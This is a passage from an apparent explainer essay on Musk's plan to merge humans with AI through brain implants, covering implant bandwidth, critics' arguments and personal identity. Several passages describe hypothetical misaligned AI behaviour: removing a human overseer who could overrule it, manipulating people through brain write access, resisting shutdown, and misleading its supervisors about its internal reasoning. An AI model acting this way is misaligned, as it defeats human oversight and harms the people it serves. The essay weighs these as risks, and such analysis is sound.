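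Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, separates what an implant records, what software can decode from the recording, and what a person can confirm as their own. The gaps between them are enormous. Sampling 1,024 electrodes 20,000 times a second at ten bits a sample, roughly what Neuralink's hardware does, yields about 200 million bits per second, while Arbaugh's cursor used about eight.

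Some of the difference is noise, and some is things the person never meant to express. Someone may think of a word and then choose a better one, or prepare a movement and then cancel it. Software can use such signals, for instance to guess the word a patient is about to attempt. But an implant that transmitted every word a person thought of would gain speed mainly by sending things they had decided not to say. Jiang expects large gains at first, as implants bypass damaged nerves and decode more accurately, and then diminishing gains as choosing and confirming become the slow part.

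Jiang offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, and concedes that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans than behaviour reveals. Mammalian evolution gives a reason to doubt that. Brain volume has grown several thousandfold, yet the timing of brain rhythms has barely changed, perhaps because brains have always had to keep pace with muscles.

### What implants achieve now

Researchers usually score cursor control by the number of targets a person hits. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding*, a study of a surface implant, subtracts misses from hits, multiplies the result by the bits per target, and divides by the time. With 1,024 targets on the screen, each is worth ten bits, so a person who makes 50 hits and 10 misses in a minute scores 6.7 bits per second.

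Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second on a test of this kind, where its engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* used a different test and measured an ordinary mouse at 5 to 6, so scores from different tests are hard to compare. The text rates below use Zheng and Meister's figure of one bit per character.

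| Activity | Means | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking at 160 words per minute | Voice | 13 |
| Typing at 120 words per minute | Fingers | 10 |
| Hitting targets with a cursor | Neuralink's threads | 8 |
| Attempting speech at 78 words per minute | Surface implant | 6.5 |
| Attempting speech at 62 words per minute | Penetrating implant | 5 |
| Imagining handwriting at 90 characters per minute | Penetrating implant | 1.5 |
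| Typing at 20 characters per minute | Synchron's stent and an eye tracker | 0.3 |

Synchron's figure is from its first two patients, who moved the cursor with their eyes and used the implant to click. On this evidence the stent doesn't match the threads, so Neuralink's decision not to go through blood vessels doesn't violate Ienca's rule. The comparison with surface implants is closer. The two speech results came out in the same month of 2023, and the surface implant was faster but had a much smaller vocabulary.

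Penetrating implants have since become very accurate. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, has used one from the University of California, Davis for two years without researchers present. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that it decodes his speech with 99% accuracy and that he works full time. For someone who can't otherwise speak clearly, that benefit could easily justify a penetrating implant. Harrell's has 256 electrodes, a quarter as many as Neuralink's.

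### A thousand times faster

Cursor control is already close to what a hand can do with a mouse, and speech implants would have to get two or three times faster to match ordinary talking. Musk's plan needs much larger gains. A thousandfold gain on 39 bits per second, the most generous figure for speech, would give 39,000 bits per second. The trillion bits per second that Musk attributes to computers is about 26 million times higher. After a millionfold gain, the top of his range, computers would still be about 26,000 times faster.

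The trillion is a poor comparison, though, because it is a rate for raw data exchanged between machines, while the 39 is a rate for information in speech. By Zheng and Meister's typing formula, an AI that writes a hundred words per second produces only 500 bits per second, about 50 times as many as a fast typist. Someone who became a thousand times faster could outwrite it, but they would also have to think of what to write a thousand times faster, and the AI's owner could respond by running more copies.

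## Would a merged person control the AI, or remain the same person?

Even if engineers solve all of these problems, and anyone who wants a safe implant can have one with as much bandwidth as they like, Musk's plan still depends on his fourth step, in which a fast enough link makes the AI part of the person. Several critics of this step think superintelligence is a real danger, and some would welcome better implants.

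### Who decides inside the pair

Richard Price made the most direct objection in 2017, arguing that a merger would recreate the control problem on a smaller scale, inside each person. If the machine does most of the thinking in a merged mind, something must still make it obey the brain, just as humanity would need a way to direct a separate AI more capable than itself.

Urban argues that a merged mind would contain no separate AI that could disobey the person. He says the cortex and the limbic system feel like one self, and the AI would join them. People do sometimes identify with a device in this way, as the epilepsy patient in Samuel's article did with her implant. Trent McConaghy, who promotes BCIs as an answer to AI risk, thinks this comes naturally. His slides for *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces* describe a bicycle as becoming part of its rider and a keyboard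 as becoming part of its typist.

Unlike a bicycle, an AI could have goals of its own, and feeling that it is part of you tells you little about what it would do then. The feeling could also make things worse, by removing the suspicion people can have toward a chatbot. Urban's merged person says "Aha! I got it" when the AI solves a problem, and would presumably say the same if the AI had given them a bad answer that served its own goals.

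The analogy with the brain is also disputed. niplav calls it "leaky" because people fear that an AI would be a smarter agent with different goals, and the limbic system isn't that to the cortex. Musk could reply that the AI corresponds to the cortex instead. In his 2024 version, the AI is the newer, smarter layer, and it serves the brain as the cortex serves the limbic system. The entrepreneur Jed McCaleb accepts the same picture in *We have to Upgrade* (2023), hoping that people might become "something like the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex" (the amygdala is a part of the limbic system involved in emotion).

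The analogy is weak even with the AI as the cortex and the human as the limbic system. The cortex and the limbic system grow in one body and die together, whereas an AI in a data centre loses nothing when its human dies. The cortex also does not reliably serve the limbic system. People diet, and they use contraception, which satisfies a drive while defeating the purpose it evolved for. An AI that treated its human as people treat their appetites could keep that human content while pursuing other goals.

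An AI that acted on every thought wouldn't work either. Writing in The Conversation in 2017, the roboticist Michael Milford points out that brains produce fleeting thoughts and unconscious biases that a machine ought to ignore, much as a military robot ought to ignore an unlawful order. The machine would therefore have to judge which of a person's thoughts to act on. Giving it that discretion is a problem if people are merging with AI because they don't trust it.

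An article from the World Economic Forum (2017) lists "fewer self-generated thoughts" and a loss of free will among the possible results of merging. Strad, a more hopeful writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that making an AI part of us would tie its motives to ours more strongly than programming could, but leaves open whether people connected to a superintelligence would fully control it. Strad's suggestion depends on the answer, because the AI's motives could also change ours.

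### An AI worth linking to

Carl Shulman, who has long written about AI risk, objects that the plan "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with, and so is superfluous", in a remark quoted by a commenter under niplav's post. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can. Anyone who already had an aligned AGI would have solved the problem the plan is meant to solve, and could ask the AGI to build the brain link later if they still wanted it.

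niplav argues that linking a human to an unaligned AI would be worse than useless. An AI that pursues a goal single-mindedly will do better if nobody can interfere. A human who can overrule its decisions from inside the system might get in the way, so the AI has a reason, even without malice, to remove that human or take away the power to overrule it. niplav allows for an exception if the AI doesn't maximise anything, but says nobody has yet worked out exactly what that would mean.

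The implant would also give such an AI the means to act. People have some defences against manipulative talk because their ancestors lived among others who tried it, but they have had no practice at resisting signals sent straight to their neurons. An implant that only reads the brain avoids this danger, but it can't give Musk what he wants, because the AI's ideas have to enter the brain before they can feel like the person's own.

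Software already writes to some patients' brains. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes adaptive deep brain stimulation, in which an algorithm tracks brain signals and adjusts the stimulation to steady the symptoms of movement disorders. So write access isn't always reckless, but this algorithm has one narrow job under medical supervision and no other purpose involving the patient. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, Shulman (2023) writes that giving an advanced AI read-write access to human brains "doesn't seem like the thing to do" if you don't trust it.

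Shulman's comment also answers Musk's newer argument, that an implant would let AI learn what people want. He says an AI trying to help would understand ordinary speech very well, and the bottleneck is more likely to be how fast people think. Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second supports this view.

A defender might retreat from fusion and say that implants would at least help people supervise an AI that stays separate. niplav's reply is a piece of arithmetic. Imagine that an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and its human supervisor can check 100 of them:

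- Without an implant, the supervisor checks 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- With an implant that doubles the supervisor's speed, it is 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
- Once the AI also doubles its speed, it is 200 of 2,000, or 10% again.

If the AI kept doubling, it would eventually cancel any fixed gain. Ten doublings would cancel even the thousandfold gain that Musk hopes for, because 2^10 is 1,024.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that an enhanced supervisor might understand previously incomprehensible decisions, which is worth more than checking faster. A temporary lead could also be valuable if people used it to fix the AI. But as niplav says, faster interaction doesn't help much until someone knows what kind of interaction makes an AI safe.

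### The slow half

Even if the AI is cooperative and works well with the human, the pair still has to compete with AI that has no human attached. Milford expects people to be useful at first, filling in for the machine at tasks such as judging context, but as the machine improves there is less reason to keep them involved. niplav adds that the machine would have to wait for the human and translate its increasingly alien ideas into human concepts.

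The computer scientist Hugo de Garis takes this to an extreme. In his paper *The Artilect War*, he estimates how fast the brain handles information:

10^11 neurons × 10^4 connections each × 10 bits per second = 10^16 bits per second

He then imagines a handheld machine that stores one bit on every atom and switches each bit a quadrillion times a second. It would process 10^40 bits per second, a trillion trillion times as many as the brain. Someone who added such hardware to their head would be almost entirely machine, and he expects opponents of superintelligent machines to see little difference between that person and the machines they oppose. De Garis (2012), in *Humanity Won't Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned*, makes the point with a cubic millimetre of sand, which he says could compute a quintillion times as much as a brain.

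These numbers describe what physics might permit and aren't a forecast. He expected one-bit-per-atom storage by about 2020, and no such handheld device exists. Switching atoms quickly also isn't the same as intelligence. But the argument doesn't depend on a figure anywhere near a trillion trillion. If the machine did a thousand times as much useful thinking as the brain, the human share would be about 0.1%.

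Kurzweil, who has wanted to connect brains to computers for decades, concedes most of this. In *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), he recommended sending tiny robots into the brain to link its neurons to computers, but admitted that this would keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades", until about the middle of this century. After that, a hybrid brain would be "99.999…% nonbiological" and the biological part "pretty trivial". This doesn't trouble him, because he sees machine intelligence as descended from human intelligence and therefore as the next step for the same civilisation. McConaghy accepts a similar ending. His slides show the silicon part of the mind overtaking the biological part until only silicon is left, with the reassurance that "it's all still you".

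That may be a fine future, but it gives up much of what Musk promised. If the human part can dwindle to nothing, the outcome depends on what the machine part values, and merging has only postponed the question of what those values should be. A government that could enforce a law everywhere requiring each powerful AI to have a human in it, however slow, could also restrict the AI directly. Musk turned to merging because he didn't expect governments to do that.

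### Two timetables

Kurzweil's couple of decades also assumes that the implants arrive before the AI does. McCaleb, who thinks humans have no good future unless they become superintelligent too, guessed in March 2023 that AGI was three to four years away and that people would lose control of it two or three years later, or about six years from then. He thought upgrading human minds would take about 15 years. On those estimates, people would lose control around 2029 and the upgrade would be ready around 2038.

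He attached wide error bars, and readers thought the second estimate was the optimistic one. One commenter wrote that even if scientists already had a prototype that reliably enhanced chimpanzees, adapting and testing it for people would probably take 15 years. Another had started a neuroscience doctorate to work on enhancement, then decided that substantial gains were 50 to 75 years away and left to study machine learning.

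The state of implants in late 2026 supports the pessimists' view. Neuralink's implant is still experimental, and NEO, the BCI that China approved in March, is for people paralysed by spinal cord injuries. Even Musk wants healthy people to wait for years. Neuralink's new trial will follow each participant for 24 months, while AI companies now replace their best models within months. Nobody can buy an implant that would help them keep up with the AI systems of 2026, let alone later ones, even if Musk's announcement that superintelligence has already arrived is premature.

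Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the race towards superintelligence, compare the plan to improving horses. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that "you don't get cyborg horses as fast as racecars before racecars", even with a twenty-year head start, though they grant that someone could in principle build such a horse. Part of the trouble is that screens and keyboards already work well. To teach someone a skill faster than reading does, an implant would have to fit the new knowledge into their existing beliefs and habits, and scientists don't know the format in which brains store those.

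Shulman expects enhanced people to keep up with AI for only a few weeks or months, less time than Kurzweil expects, because AI that does AI research would improve quickly while brains stayed much the same. They disagree mainly about how fast AI would improve at that stage, and Shulman's estimate seems the better guess if AI does take over the research.

McCaleb hopes AI will speed up the science of implants, perhaps through an AGI that stays aligned long enough to help. It might, but then people would be trusting the AI before the merger that was supposed to make it trustworthy. Shulman also doubts that such an AI would work on implants. He expects it to develop whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer), which he thinks would be far more powerful.

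### Would it still be you?

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks McConaghy's philosophical claim that "it's all still you" could be wrong, and that the mistake could be fatal. According to Robitzki, in *Scientist*, she wrote in the Financial Times that merging with AI could amount to "suicide for the human mind". *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract in Nautilus from her book *Artificial You*, describes two ways this might happen.

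Merging with AI could end a person's existence in two ways. Suppose chips gradually replace brain tissue, including the tissue that makes the person conscious. If chips can't support consciousness, the person's experience ends, though the body may go on talking and behaving as before. If chips can support it, the changes could still add up until whoever is left is somebody else. Either way, the person might not know in advance that the next upgrade was the last one they would survive.

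Neuralink's threads don't replace any tissue, so neither danger applies to Arbaugh. Both apply to the later stages that McConaghy and Kurzweil look forward to, and how serious the dangers are depends on what a person is. Someone who thinks a person is their physical brain should refuse to have it replaced, while someone who thinks the self is an illusion wouldn't believe they had a self to lose, though Schneider notes that they might still want to add more intelligence to the universe.

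Most enthusiasts for merging hold a third view, patternism, according to which a person is the pattern of information processing in their brain, much like a program. Kurzweil defends it by pointing out that the brain's molecules are constantly replaced, and that those in its neurons are replaced within a month. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. That pattern can last for years, even though the water changes every millisecond. If the pattern is what matters, silicon could carry it as well as cells do.

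Schneider replies with a case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The scan succeeds, and Jake finds himself still in the scanner with the tumour. The android has his pattern and believes it is Jake. But there are now two of them, and one person can't be two people, so having Jake's pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. Schneider considers also requiring that a person follow one continuous path through space and time. Only the man in the scanner does, so the copying hasn't saved Jake.

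A patternist could still say that both men carry on Jake's life and that there is no further fact about which is really him. That view is strange but consistent. A defender of implants has an easier answer, because a gradual merger makes no duplicate. The person follows a single continuous path, so the merger passes the test that the android failed.

Patternism causes a different problem for merging, though. The pattern in Kurzweil's stream stays the same as the water changes, but a merger would change the pattern itself. If 99.999% of the pattern ends up being new, it is hard to see why a patternist should call it the same one. The best reply is probably that growing up also changes a person's pattern greatly. An adult thinks very little like the five-year-old they used to be, yet hardly anyone believes that the child died.

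For AI safety, whether the merged being still cares about what people care about matters more than whether it counts as the same person. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, in a 2015 survey that a commenter quotes under niplav's post, think this depends on the design. Someone's values might stay roughly intact if the extension were built like the original brain and integrated slowly, but might not if the brain were linked to very different programs. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's speculation that people could hand over so many skills to unconscious modules that they stopped experiencing anything, and that such people would outcompete those who refused.

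### Surgery as a warning sign

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a simpler objection. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he suggests that if people need brain surgery to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake somewhere earlier. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book, he argues that the mistake is building AI to pursue a fixed objective, since nobody can write down an objective that covers everything people care about. A capable enough machine will then pursue the wrong thing very effectively, and will resist being switched off because it can't reach its objective while off. Russell wants engineers to stop building AI this way, which would deal with the danger at its source without brain surgery.

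Musk could agree about the mistake, since he would have preferred not to build superintelligence at all, but his defenders doubt that anyone can still correct it. McCaleb treats AGI as inevitable and expects any alignment to be unstable, and Hyperdimensional argues that strict limits would take "an unprecedented degree of government surveillance and coercion". If they are right, Russell's remark doesn't count against the surgery, because people would still want protection from a mistake they can't undo. But it is still a reason to try changing how a few companies build AI first. That looks hard, though less hard than operating on billions of healthy people, and by Shulman's argument the operations wouldn't work unless the companies had got the AI right anyway.

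### What implants might still do

Yudkowsky and Soares call the project of keeping pace with AI "doomed", but they favour making people smarter, because smarter people might find a way out. This is the best case for BCIs in AI safety, though those people would have to find that way out before anyone built superintelligence.

This approach has two problems besides the timetable. Shulman points out that much of the variation in people's intelligence comes from early brain development, so a device fitted to an adult may not add much. The devices also wouldn't be reserved for safety researchers. If the people making AI more powerful get them too, both the danger and the solution would arrive sooner, and niplav thinks the net benefit could be zero unless implants make people wiser as well as smarter.

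Implants might also improve supervision in ways the doubling calculation leaves out. niplav imagines a person following an AI's reasoning as it happens and catching its attempts to hide its thoughts, or human minds doing the long-term planning while the AI handles only short tasks. These ideas are more specific than anything Musk has proposed. But a person planning at human speed would again be slower than the AI, and an AI that understood its supervisor well could arrange its internal processes to mislead anyone inspecting them.

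Another hope is that brain data could teach AI what people value. niplav doubts that the brain stores its ultimate values separately from habits and plans, in a form an AI could simply read. The data would also be useful to people with other aims. Bain, McCay and Singh, in *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* (2026), suggest that neurotechnology may produce better models of the brain, which AI researchers could then use. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, agreed in a December 2025 interview, *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)*, that brains and AI systems are turning out to be more alike than researchers had believed. If so, they should be easier to connect, and AI developers could learn more from brain recordings.

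Shulman mentions one use that needs few implants. If the American and Chinese leaders agreed a treaty on AGI, a BCI might let each confirm that the other was telling the truth about it. The BCI would have to read intentions far more reliably than the "brain fingerprinting" that Samuel criticises, and both leaders would have to agree to use it.
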